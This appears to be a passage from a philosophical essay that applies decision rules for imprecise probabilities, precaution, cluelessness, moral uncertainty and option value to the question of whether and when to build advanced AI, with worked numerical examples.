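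Many philosophers therefore represent such ignorance by a set of probabilities, which they call imprecise probabilities. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) support this on the grounds that any exact figure would be arbitrary and that thin evidence is compatible with many figures. They also reject averaging over the set, because that requires an exact probability for each candidate figure. It seems to them close to incoherent to admit that exact probabilities are arbitrary and then demand them for the averaging.

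The philosopher Adam Elga objects that no plausible rule tells people how to act on a set of probabilities. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, answers that they don't need a special rule. Following Sarah Moss, he argues that people who have to act must identify with one precise probability for that decision. This makes action possible, but anyone deciding about AI would still have to identify with a figure of about 12.5 or about 25.5 per cent, and which one they choose determines their decision.

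### Rules that leave the choice open

The *maximality* rule rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. It rejects never building, because delaying is better by at least 5 points throughout the range. It permits both building now and delaying, since each is better than the other at some levels of risk. The rationale is that if the evidence doesn't favour one probability over another, it can't support a verdict that depends on which one is right.

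Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it is the best one on at least one probability in the set. The two rules agree here but can differ. Suppose people could also choose a shorter delay, which loses 6 points and cuts the risk by a quarter. It does better than the full delay at a 1 per cent risk (93 to 89.5) and better than building now at 50 per cent (56.5 to 50). Neither alternative is better across the whole range, so maximality permits the shorter delay. Levi's rule forbids it because, at every risk in the range, either building now or the full delay is better. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, contrasts the two rules. The "pairwise comparisons" in its title are the kind used in maximality.

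Critics of maximality say that it permits too much. An online essay, *A note against the maximality rule*, applies it to someone who thinks that a pause in AI development has a 45 to 65 per cent chance of lowering existential risk. Under the rule, she may support the pause, oppose it or ignore it. Most of her range favours the pause, yet she is permitted the same choices as someone who thinks the odds are exactly even.

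A small bonus on either side would settle the choice for the person with even odds but leave all the other's options open. But the essay is right that only the ends of the range matter. If the risk of building now lay between 1 and 21 per cent, building now would be better almost everywhere in that range, and delay would be better by half a point at the very top. Maximality would still permit both. A defender of maximality can answer that "almost everywhere" assumes each part of the range deserves equal weight, which people with thin evidence can't say. This reply is consistent, but it means that a government could cite the rule in support of either policy.

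A series of permitted steps can also end badly. Suppose a government stops a launch in favour of delay, then changes its mind and launches after all, losing 1 point to the disruption. Maximality permits each step, but the resulting launch is worse, whatever the risk, than the one the government stopped. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by adopting Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea of "wise choice", which requires people to compare whole plans at the start. The government may launch at once or delay, but it may not plan to start a delay and then abandon it.

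### Rules that prepare for the worst

Someone who wants a definite answer could choose the option whose worst expected value is highest, a rule known as *gamma-maximin*. The worst expected values are 50 for building now, 65 for delay and 60 for never building, so the rule selects delay, which guarantees an expected value of at least 65 wherever in the range the true risk lies. The rule's weakness is that its choice depends entirely on the pessimistic end of the range. If the range ran up to 61 per cent, the worst expected value for delay would fall to 59.5 and the rule would select never building. That would be half a point better than delay if the risk turned out to be 61 per cent, but 29.5 points worse if it turned out to be 1 per cent.

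*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several such rules, including the optimistic gamma-maximax, which ranks options by their best expected value and favours building now. According to Stewart, both Troffaes and Seidenfeld prefer Levi's rule to gamma-maximin. A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected values. It favours building now only if the best value gets more than about 61 per cent of the weight. The rule doesn't specify that weight, so choosing it is as arbitrary as choosing a probability.

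*Minimax regret* selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one. If the risk is 50 per cent, building now falls 15 points short of delay. If the risk is 1 per cent, delay falls 9.5 points short of building now, and never building falls 39 short. The rule therefore selects delay. Unlike gamma-maximin, it counts missed benefits as well as dangers. If delay were impossible, minimax regret would favour building now, with a maximum regret of 10, over never building, with 39. Gamma-maximin would favour never building by 60 to 50.

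The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody should take can change the verdict on the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that brings an extra 10 points but raises the risk by half. At a 1 per cent risk it is worth 108.5, so delay would fall 19 points short of the best option. Building now would still fall at most 15 short, and the crash programme could fall 30 short. The rule therefore rejects the crash programme but switches from delay to building now. This violates a condition that Stewart calls perhaps the most central in the theory of choice, that an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed. Although one could reply that the verdict should depend on what else was possible because regret does, it would be odd to abandon a delay because of a reckless proposal that everyone turned down.

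Plain *maximin* ignores probabilities and compares the worst possible outcomes. These are 0 for building now, −10 for delay and 60 for never building, so maximin forbids building at any time. The rule makes some sense for people who know nothing about the probabilities, but it would still forbid building if the risk were known to be one in a trillion.

All these verdicts assume that a delay halves the risk. The last column of the next table covers the case where a delay may either halve the risk or leave it unchanged, with unknown probabilities. The worst expected value of delay then drops to 40.

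| Rule | Delay halves the risk | Delay may achieve nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | now or delay | now, delay or never |
| E-admissibility | now or delay | now, delay or never |
| Gamma-maximin | delay | never |
| Minimax regret | delay | now |
| Maximin | never | never |
| Gamma-maximax | now | now |

If delay is certain to help, gamma-maximin and minimax regret both favor delaying advanced AI. If delay might not help, gamma-maximin forbids building it, while minimax regret requires building it now. Cautious people who know equally little about the risk can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they most want to avoid a bad result or a missed opportunity.

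### Precaution against what?

Governments often deal with unknown probabilities by appealing to a precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, says that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Sven Ove Hansson suggested that maximin could formalize the principle.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, accepts maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls. The people deciding must have little or no reliable information about the probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, and Hopster observes that everyone who writes on the principle agrees with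 this last condition.

The choice about advanced AI seems to meet every condition except the second. People who never build AI keep their 60 points but forgo up to 40 more, some of which would come from treatments for people who will otherwise die. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with 60, but a cancer patient would not be. So Gardiner's principle forbids building AI only if the possible gains are much smaller than optimists think. Otherwise it neither forbids nor permits building AI, and people have to decide in some other way.

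*There is no core to precaution* questions whether Gardiner's version captures what careful people do. The paper describes several precautionary practices from navigation, argues that no one can rank them as weaker or stronger, and concludes that no single decision rule covers them all. If this is right, someone could take precautions with AI, such as testing it in stages, without accepting any of the rules in the table.

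The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that inaction carries risks too. A principle that forbids whatever might cause serious harm also forbids doing nothing, so it gives no guidance. Maximin has the same problem. The example assumed that never building was worth 60 for certain, but an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity even without AI, so the worst outcome of never building is also 0. Never building then ties with building now, and maximin rules out only delay, because the losses from delay would add slightly to those from a catastrophe.

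Daniel Steel, who defends the precautionary principle, requires its users to apply it consistently. A precaution is justified only if the standard of evidence and harm used to support it doesn't also count against it. This rules out far-fetched objections, such as that a ban on AI might anger some unknown power. But a permanent ban on advanced AI looks hard to justify by this test. If a credible argument that AI could cause extinction is enough to require a precaution, then a credible argument that humanity will need AI to survive some other danger should count against a permanent ban. A delay of a few years is easier to justify, because fewer of those dangers are likely to arise in that time.

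Precautionary principles also conflict with accepting a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for a large benefit. Suppose someone forbids any option that is sufficiently more likely than its rival to end in catastrophe, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and neither has a negligible probability. She contradicts herself if she also thinks that a large benefit sometimes makes such an option acceptable. Martin Peterson proved an earlier result of this kind, but critics thought it assumed that all probabilities and all values can be compared. Steel, for instance, saw no principled way to say how large a benefit would exactly offset a given rise in the chance of catastrophe. Stewart shows that the contradiction arises without this assumption, as long as the riskier option is acceptable in at least one pair of options.

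Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. People first keep only the options that are best on at least one probability, as Levi recommends, and then use gamma-maximin to choose among them. In the original example, building now and delaying both pass the first step, and gamma-maximin then selects delaying. Steel, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches have explored the reverse order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. If never building is safe, that order rules out building. Stewart's version seems better suited to AI, because it doesn't require giving up every benefit for a small reduction in risk. But it also selects never building if a delay may achieve nothing.

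### Who has to prove what?

Precaution can also determine who bears the burden of proof. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) puts it on those who want to build artificial general intelligence: they would have to demonstrate that the risks are manageable. He says this is not a ban.

Klotz argues from evolutionary history that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to endanger itself, since every great power it brings can also do great harm. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small and able to eat many things, and there is no sign that intelligence helped. If he is right, AI might be dangerous even with exactly the goals its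 developers intended.

This evidence is weak, as Klotz partly recognises. Horseshoe crabs are well known because they survived. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and almost all of those lacked general intelligence too. Klotz admits that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid, but replies that no species has yet prevented its own extinction in this way, and that intelligence has so far created dangers faster than it has removed them. His reply is a reason to doubt that more intelligence will make people safer, but it falls far short of showing that it won't.

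The precautionary principle doesn't clearly support Klotz's conclusion either. In the version he quotes, uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions, but that leaves open who has to prove what. He could instead argue that developers should bear the burden of proof because they would create the risk and profit from it, and because they know the most about their own systems. But supporters of a delay would also impose harm on others, since some patients will die during it.

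The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, because it then decides what to do in the meantime. Building now is better than delay if the risk is below 20 per cent, but the evidence allows anything from 1 to 50 per cent, so neither developers nor supporters of delay can prove their case. People should therefore wait if the burden is on developers, but developers may go ahead if it is on supporters of delay.

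A burden of proof also needs a specific standard, and "manageable" is too vague. Stuart Russell would make developers prove that the chance of extinction is below about one in 100 million. Nobody could prove that about a superintelligent system with present knowledge, so this standard would amount to a ban until the science improved. Showing that the risk is below 20 per cent would be far easier. By the same reasoning, someone who wants a permanent ban ought to show that never building is better than building later. In the original example, they would have to show that the risk of building now is above 60 per cent.

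### Cluelessness

So far, only the range of risks has been unknown. But choices about AI will also affect who is born, which governments last and what later generations believe. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects are a problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Stewart mentions the example of someone who saves a child from drowning in the Danube, and the child grows up to commit mass atrocities. The visible results of an act are a tiny part of all its results, so if only results matter, we have almost no idea what we ought to do. Lenman took this as a reason to doubt that consequences are our main guide. On his view, consequences don't settle whether to build AI, but other reasons, such as the lack of consent, could still count.

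Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases are harmless. Helping someone across the road is just as likely to prevent a future tyrant's birth as to cause it, so the two possibilities cancel out and you can act on what you know. She thinks the serious cases are those where we have particular reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no way to weigh them. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) combines this serious kind of cluelessness with the maximality rule and concludes that it threatens many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed.

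His example, which Kollin and colleagues retell, compares a charity that grants wishes to sick children with one that supplies bed nets against malaria. The nets save lives, but the resulting larger population might speed up progress or use up resources. Kollin and colleagues assign a value of 10 to saving a child, 1 to granting a wish, and either −100 or 50 to the future, depending on whether resources run out. The chance that they run out is 30 per cent if you pay for the wish, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent if you pay for the nets. Paying for the wish then has an expected value of 6, and paying for the nets has one between −60 and 15, so maximality permits either.

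Applied to AI, this would make maximality even more permissive. If each option might turn out hundreds of points better or worse for later generations than any other, and nobody could weigh those possibilities, then no option would beat another under every assignment of probabilities. Building now, building later and never building would all be permissible.

Some philosophers who give priority to the far future think AI is an exception, because extinction is permanent and we know it is bad. Greaves and William MacAskill say that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified. We may know that extinction would be bad without knowing which actions make it more likely. Research on dangerous viruses could prevent a pandemic or help someone start one, and warnings about a catastrophe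 may give ideas to people who want to cause it.

This answer is more convincing about donations than about the launch. A superintelligence that kills everyone does so soon after someone switches it on, and not switching it on prevents that particular disaster. The effect of a delay on safety is less direct, because researchers might use the time well or more careless developers might take the lead. People may therefore be much less clueless about whether launching is dangerous than about whether waiting will help.

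### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Most people would pay for the bed nets and not worry about the distant effects. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this reaction into a rule, which they call *bracketing*. In its simplest form, the rule is to set aside everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better, and decide by what happens to the rest. In the charity case, we set aside future generations, and saving a life then beats granting a wish by 10 to 1.

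The simple form has a serious flaw because it can favour an option that is certain to do less good in total. Suppose building now would give today's patients 1 point and one of two later generations 10, while delay would give the other later generation 20, and nobody knows which generation would be which. It is then unclear which option is better for each later generation, so the rule excludes both and favours building now for the patients' sake, even though building would yield 11 points in total and delay 20. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a second form, in which people look for the largest groups for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better. Here the largest such group is everyone, so the second form favours delay.

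Both forms can produce cyclical rankings of the options. The next table uses figures from Kollin and colleagues, but relabels their options and beneficiaries to fit AI.

| Option | Today's patients | Later generations, if things go one way | Later generations, if things go the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Delay | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Never build | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Each of the three options loses to one of the others. Building now beats delay because either could be better for later generations, so only the patients count, and they do better if AI is built now. Delay beats never building for the same reason. But never building beats building now, because it is better for later generations in both cases, and by more than the patients lose.

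Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing is a guide to choosing and need not rank the options as better or worse. For a circle like this, they suggest a rule that permits all three options, so it does not settle whether to build. To keep people from switching around the circle and ending up worse off, they first rule out any plan that is worse than another on ordinary grounds, then bracket only among the remaining plans. They are not confident this is the best version, and they suspect it sometimes fails to recommend gathering useful information.

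*Bracketing cluelessness* concludes that bracketing favours helping people in the near future. But this doesn't mean people can ignore the danger from AI, because loss of control threatens everyone alive today, even if we set aside those not yet born. A commenter on a forum post of the same name about the theory pointed out that AI might soon kill the people whom bed nets save.

The remaining choice is much like the one in Bostrom's model, which favours launching at once only if the risk is below about 32 per cent, assuming the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. A range from 1 to 50 per cent includes values above and below that threshold. If everyone now alive counts as one group, bracketing therefore does not settle whether to build now or delay. It still counts against never building, because even a 50 per cent risk is well below Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent.

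The verdict changes if people who are terminally ill count as a separate group. They won't live through a long delay, so building now is better for them at every risk in the range. Because the answer for everyone else is still unclear, bracketing would set aside more than eight billion people and recommend building now on the patients' interests alone. Anyone who uses bracketing to decide about AI needs a reason for dividing people into groups one way rather than another.

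## Can reasons drawn from different moral views be compared?

People who agree on every fact about AI can still get opposite answers from Bostrom's model and Binder's, because Bostrom counts only people who already exist and Binder counts the survival of humanity. Someone who finds both ways of counting plausible is in much the same position as a government described in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). The government knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect present and future people, but it doesn't know how much weight to give the future ones, and more climate research won't settle that.

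Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident in a person-affecting view and 30 per cent in an impersonal one. Building advanced AI now is better than delaying by 10 units on the person-affecting view, but worse by 1,000 on the impersonal view. The numbers are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic, since far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

### Going with the likelier view

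She could act on the view she finds most credible, a method known as My Favourite Theory. She would then build now. The method is easy to use, but the result depends on how she divides up her theories. Suppose she notices that her person-affecting view comes in three versions, which discount the future at different rates, and she gives them 25, 25 and 20 per cent. All three still favour building now. But the impersonal view, at 30 per cent, is now her favourite, so she would delay under this method.

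Gustafsson and Torpman, who defend the method, reply that versions belong to the same theory if she is certain they will never conflict about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues answer that nearly all versions of a theory conflict in some case. Her credence would then be divided among many theories, each with a small share, and she might have to follow one with a credence of 2 per cent even if all the others imply that she should do something else.

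She could instead choose the option most likely to be right. That is building now, which has a 70 per cent chance of being right however she divides the versions. But this method ignores how much is at stake, so she would still build now even if the impersonal view favoured delay by a billion units.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for an option. Suppose someone has 70% confidence in a view that favours building advanced AI now by 10 units, and 30% confidence in a view that favours delay by 1,000 units. Multiplying each amount by her confidence in the view gives 0.7 × 10 = 7 for building now and 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 for delay, so under this approach she should delay.

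They argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Moral truths, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise, but that is no reason to treat uncertainty about them differently. The digits of pi couldn't have been otherwise either, and if you don't know the thousandth digit, it is still sensible to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. They also describe Sophie, who is sure she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out before she could decide what to eat.

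### The size of a unit

The calculation makes sense only if a unit is the same size on both views. But a moral view may imply that one difference is twice as large as another without fixing the size of a unit, just as one can measure the same temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If a unit on the impersonal scale were worth less than about one forty-third of a unit on the person-affecting scale, building now would be the better option.

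Views that differ only about who counts seem to have a natural common unit. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian view that counts only people now alive with one that counts everyone. Both views agree about choices that affect only the living, so an extra year for a living person can serve as the unit for both. If her two views differ only about who counts, 10 and 1,000 are comparable, and the case for delay is strong.

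Other pairs of views are harder to compare. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might value their gains more than a utilitarian does, or value other people's gains less, and nothing in the view shows which. Suppose a drug would give two people nine more years each. Setting the value of saving the second person equal on the two views makes one priority unit worth nine utilitarian units if both people have lived for 16 years, but almost twice as many if both have lived for 64. So someone whose person-affecting view gives priority to the worst off has no obvious way to compare it with a utilitarian view that counts future people.

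With a common unit, a view with very high stakes can also determine the choice even if the chooser hardly believes it. With 10 units against 1,000, she should delay if she gives the impersonal view a credence of 1 per cent. If that view put a billion units at stake, a credence of one in a hundred million would be enough. Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* that, as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value increasingly favours the total view, even for people who give it little credence. On the total view, more happy lives are always better. Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would quadruple a population of six billion but halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness is worth one unit of average happiness, a person would have to adopt the policy unless she was more than 99.99999999 per cent sure that only the average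 matters.

Critics find it unfair that one moral view can outweigh another just because the stakes are higher on that view. MacAskill and colleagues answer that only people can be treated unfairly, not theories. If the stakes really are 1,000 on one view and 10 on the other, treating them as equal would misrepresent one of the views.

This answer is harder to accept when the stakes are infinite. Suppose she gives a tiny credence to the view that imposing a risk of death without consent is infinitely wrong. That alone would make expected choiceworthiness forbid building AI. But she should presumably also give some credence to the view that leaving the sick to die is infinitely wrong, and then the method gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They point out that the same difficulty arises with ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty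 about whether churchgoers will enter an infinitely good heaven. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the method only for moral uncertainty. But it doesn't help someone deciding about AI, because the future is large enough for the problem to arise even without infinities.

### Giving each view an equal say

If two views have no common unit, she could rescale them so that equal confidence gives them equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed scoring the best available option on each view as 1 and the worst as 0. With only two options, the 10 and the 1,000 both become 1, so she builds now because she has 0.7 confidence in the view that favors it and 0.3 in the other.

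This result depends on leaving out the option of never building. Suppose never building is worse than delay by 200 units on the person-affecting view, because people alive now would miss the cures, and by 2,000 units on the impersonal view, because humanity would eventually die out from some other cause.

| Options considered | Person-affecting score | Impersonal score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
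| Two options: build now | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Two options: delay | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Three options: build now | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Three options: delay | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Three options: never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Never building ranks last on both views, yet including it as an option changes the answer from building now to delaying. The gap between building now and delaying is tiny compared with the loss from never building on the person-affecting view, but it is still half of the scale from worst to best option on the impersonal view.

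MacAskill and colleagues would equalise the variance of each view's scores (how widely they are spread) instead of the distance between the best and worst scores. They object that Lockhart's method, if applied to all possible choices at once, gives too much influence to views that divide acts only into permitted and forbidden. Under that method, someone with 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying could not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, because the lie would count as one of the worst possible acts. Their method avoids this, but it still favours building now when there are two options and delay when there are three.

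They acknowledge that their method can reverse an answer when the set of options changes. Rescaling each view across every conceivable choice would avoid this, but nobody could work out the scores, so they tentatively accept the reversals. They intend the method only for views that have no common unit. If her two views differ only about whether future people count, they would not rescale the views, and she should delay.

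### A parliament of moral views

Another method is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea, which Nick Bostrom first suggested. The delegates bargain before they vote. They expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, one can stipulate that they never notice the deception. Expecting a lottery gives the majority a reason to bargain, and the actual rule prevents an option with very few votes from winning by luck.

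In the AI case there are 70 person-affecting delegates and 30 impersonal ones. If the only options are to build now or delay, and the delegates have nothing else to trade, building now wins. A third option could be a compromise, such as a short delay with heavy spending on safety research and ordinary medicine. It might keep 8 of the 10 units that building now would gain on the person-affecting view, and 950 of the 1,000 that a full delay would gain on the impersonal view. Both groups would then prefer it to a lottery with a 70% chance of building now and a 30% chance of a full delay, from which the person-affecting delegates expect 7 units and the impersonal delegates expect 300. Maximising expected choiceworthiness with a common unit would favour the full delay over the compromise, by 300 units to about 291. Newberry and Ord think their method fits common intuitions about compromise better,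 because maximising an expected sum tends to favour extreme options.

The delegates can also trade votes if they consider several decisions together. The impersonal delegates might give up their say over hospital budgets in return for a delay to AI. But the more decisions the parliament takes at once, the harder it is to predict the result. If it takes them separately, it can end up with circular preferences, such as preferring building now to delay, delay to never building, and never building to building now. Bostrom (2009) called the parliament a metaphor "which we don't think is literally and exactly correct". When he defended his 2026 paper, he suggested that the person-affecting view could be one caucus in such a parliament.

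Some policies need little bargaining between moral views. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for changes that many moral and political outlooks would support if superintelligence were coming. One is more work on safety, since existing and future people both depend on humanity surviving the launch. But they concede that how much it matters to get the benefits soon, compared with humanity eventually reaching its full potential, depends on a person's values.

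All these methods start from one person's credences, but humanity has no single set. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, connect research on moral uncertainty with research on how to justify laws to people who disagree. This connection affects the complaint about fairness, because if 70 per cent of citizens hold one view of AI and 30 per cent hold the other, ignoring either group may be unfair to actual people. An equal say is therefore easier to defend for a government than for one person weighing her own doubts.

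### Whose interests count?

Giving citizens an equal say still leaves out everyone who isn't a citizen. Future people and animals can't vote, so their interests affect the decision only if living people care about them or the law protects them.

Two utilitarians who disagree only about animals can use the value of a human life as their common unit. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. If each of those deaths mattered a thousandth as much as a human death, together they would matter as much as 80 million human deaths, which is more than occur each year. Advanced AI could help replace meat, which would be a large reason to build it, or it could make factory farming cheaper and more widespread, which would be a large reason not to. Counting animals therefore makes the decision more important but doesn't yet favour either side.

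Whether AI systems count morally may depend on whether they have emotions. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen supports his emotional account of desire with the example of a long, boring meeting. People who go voluntarily are motivated to go, but in another sense they don't want to, because they have no positive feeling about it. An AI system that pursues a goal is motivated too, but nobody knows whether it has feelings about the goal.

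Someone could therefore be unsure both about the facts and about their moral importance, as Sophie was about chickens. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has unconscious emotions, and a 50 per cent chance that such emotions would matter morally, she should put the chance that the system matters morally for this reason at 10 per cent. If there are very many such systems, that chance is enough to matter a great deal.

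Developers will create some AI systems whatever people decide about advanced AI. If those systems can be harmed, they count on the person-affecting view too. Bostrom and colleagues warn that countries that protect artificial minds may lose business to countries that don't, so competition could erode the protections.

### Longer lives or self-government?

Even someone who is sure which moral view is right may be unable to compare two things she values. Suppose that in one future, AI systems govern well and people live to 150, but people can never take back control. In another, people govern themselves and live to 80. Many people would say that neither future is better.

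The two futures don't seem exactly equal either, because someone who found the choice hard would probably find it just as hard if people in Long lived to 152. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it also applied to the two restaurants and the concert.

Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared. Ruth Chang thinks they can. She starts with a version of Long in which people give up self-government for one extra day of life, which is clearly worse than Free. Each later version adds another day, until people live to 150. It is hard to believe that a single day could make two comparable futures incomparable. Chang concludes that they remain comparable throughout, so there must be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par.

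One could reply that the same reasoning would show that nobody ever goes bald, because losing a single hair never makes anyone bald. John Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. He thinks there may be no fact about whether Long is better than Free, but on any precise meaning of "better", Long is better than Free, worse or equal, so we don't need a fourth relation. He also argues that parity could not have vague boundaries. Suppose that once people in Long live to 200, it is clearly false that Free is better but unclear whether Long is. Broome thinks this asymmetry already makes Long better, so there would be no vague region between parity and being better. His critics reject the principle that such an asymmetry makes one option better.

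Ignorance could also explain the hesitation. Suppose self-government is worth between 20 and 100 extra years of life, but you have no idea where in that range. Long offers 70 extra years, so you can't tell which future is better. Raising that to 72 years would change the answer only if the true value lay between 70 and 72, a chance of 1 in 40. So you would still hesitate after a small improvement, even if there were a precise fact about which future was better.

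This explanation is more plausible for AI than for restaurants, because nobody has lived to 150 or been governed by machines. People's difficulty in comparing these futures is therefore weak evidence that the futures are on a par.

### What may a chooser do?

People can sometimes choose well without knowing exactly how two values compare. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that one option is better if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable way of filling in the missing comparison. Suppose building advanced AI would add 70 years to everyone's life but carries a 30 per cent chance of ending self-government. If self-government is worth between 20 and 100 years, the expected loss is between 6 and 30 years, so building is better throughout the range. If building were certain to end self-government, the loss would be between 20 and 100 years and neither option would be better throughout.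 The dividing line is a 70 per cent chance. (This leaves out the risk that everyone dies.)

A more extreme view is that there is no rate at which lives and liberty can be traded. If every rate is allowed, even a 0.01 per cent credence in that view could prevent the chooser from ranking most of her options. MacAskill and colleagues think the view is implausible but not impossible. They propose rescaling it by variance, as they would any other view with no common unit, so that a tiny credence has only a tiny influence.

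If the options really are on a par, the chooser may take either. She should still avoid anything clearly worse than one of them and, as with maximality, keep to her plan. Otherwise she could trade the 152-year version of Long for Free, and then trade Free for the 150-year version.

A small benefit can also settle the choice when she doesn't know which future each option would bring. Suppose that building now and building later are each equally likely to lead to Long or to Free, and that building later would also prevent a few accidents. The philosopher Caspar Hare argues that one should take the extra benefit in cases like this. That seems right, because the two options otherwise give her the same chances. A critic could object that if building later led to Long and building now led to Free, preventing a few accidents wouldn't make either future better than the other, but she doesn't know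 that this will happen.

Chang thinks people can create new reasons by committing themselves to one of two options that are on a par. Someone who could become either a philosopher or a clarinettist, for example, may give herself a reason to practise by devoting herself to music. This idea seems harder to apply to advanced AI. If a company committed itself to a future of long lives under machine rule, its staff might gain a reason to pursue that future, but the commitment would give none to the billions of people who had not made it.

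## Does uncertainty favour waiting?

A company can't settle the question for everyone by committing itself to one future, but people might be able to put off the choice until they know more. Economists have studied the value of waiting since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, examined projects that destroy nature. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road through the public forests around Paris. A government that builds the road can't get the forest back. If it keeps the forest, it can still build the road later, when it may know better how much people value the trees. Keeping the forest therefore has *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open. Henry proved that a planner who works only with average costs and benefits will make irreversible choices too often, even if he doesn't mind risk.

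According to the OECD, the value of waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The results of launching a superintelligence are uncertain and could be irreversible, so the argument for waiting depends mostly on whether people would learn anything useful in the meantime.

### What is a test worth?

Suppose the risk of catastrophe from launching advanced AI today is equally likely to be 5 or 50 per cent. Success is worth 100 points, never building it is worth 60 and catastrophe is worth 0. Launching today is worth 95 points on average if the risk is 5 per cent and 50 if it is 50 per cent, or 72.5 overall. People who had to choose between launching today and never building it should therefore launch.

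Now suppose that a test would reveal which figure is right. If the risk is 5 per cent, people launch after the test. If it is 50 per cent, they never build and keep their 60 points. With an instant test, this plan would be worth 77.5. But real tests take time, and a delayed launch will be worth less, partly because some people will die before it. If the delay lowers the value of launching by *c* points, the plan is worth 77.5 − *c*/2, since people launch in only half of cases. Waiting is better than launching today if *c* is less than 10.

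If the builder will launch whatever the test shows, waiting is worth 72.5 − *c*, which is always worse than launching today. The same is true if the result shouldn't change the decision. On Bostrom's basic now-or-never model, launching is worthwhile at any risk below 97 per cent, so someone who accepts that model would launch at 5 or at 50 per cent and doesn't need the test. The test would become useful if researchers could also learn from it how to repair a dangerous system. If they could cut a 50 per cent risk to 20, the builder would launch in both cases, and waiting would be worth 87.5 − *c*, which is better than launching today as long as *c* is below 15 points.

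*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that the common argument for waiting, that learning more is valuable, is incomplete. If a delayed launch loses 4 points and people learn nothing while they wait, their best choice afterwards is to launch, for 68.5 points, which is 8.5 better than never building. The test raises the value of waiting to 75.5, so learning adds 7 points. On Traeger's rule, people should postpone the launch if the sum of these two amounts exceeds the advantage of launching today over never launching. Here the sum is 15.5 and the advantage is 12.5, so they should wait. If the delay loses 12 points, learning is worth more, 11 points, but waiting is worth only 71.5, compared with 72.5 for launching today, so people should launch today. Learning can't have negative value in this model, so the fact that it is valuable doesn't show that people should wait for it.

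With a loss of 4 points, waiting also beats never building, by 75.5 to 60. Option value is therefore a reason against both a permanent ban and an immediate launch.

### Which choice can't people undo?

A launch that kills everyone is irreversible. But Bostrom notes that there may be no single launch, because companies may release and improve systems gradually. If people can stop after an early stage without lasting harm, that stage is more like a test than a commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people couldn't stop a superintelligence that resisted.

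Deaths during a delay are irreversible too. Waiting preserves no options for a patient who will die before the test is finished. But humanity as a whole can still launch next year, so in the example these deaths are part of the loss *c*. If *c* reflects only the share of people now alive who die before the launch, 10 points correspond to a delay of a little over four years at the death rate in Bostrom's model, and almost fifteen years at the present world rate. The right figure lies between these. Someone who also counts later generations could accept a far longer wait.

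Governments can repeal a ban but may never do so. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its seven oldest nuclear reactors for what it called a three-month moratorium, and they never reopened. But biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 resumed most of them under safety rules within about a year.

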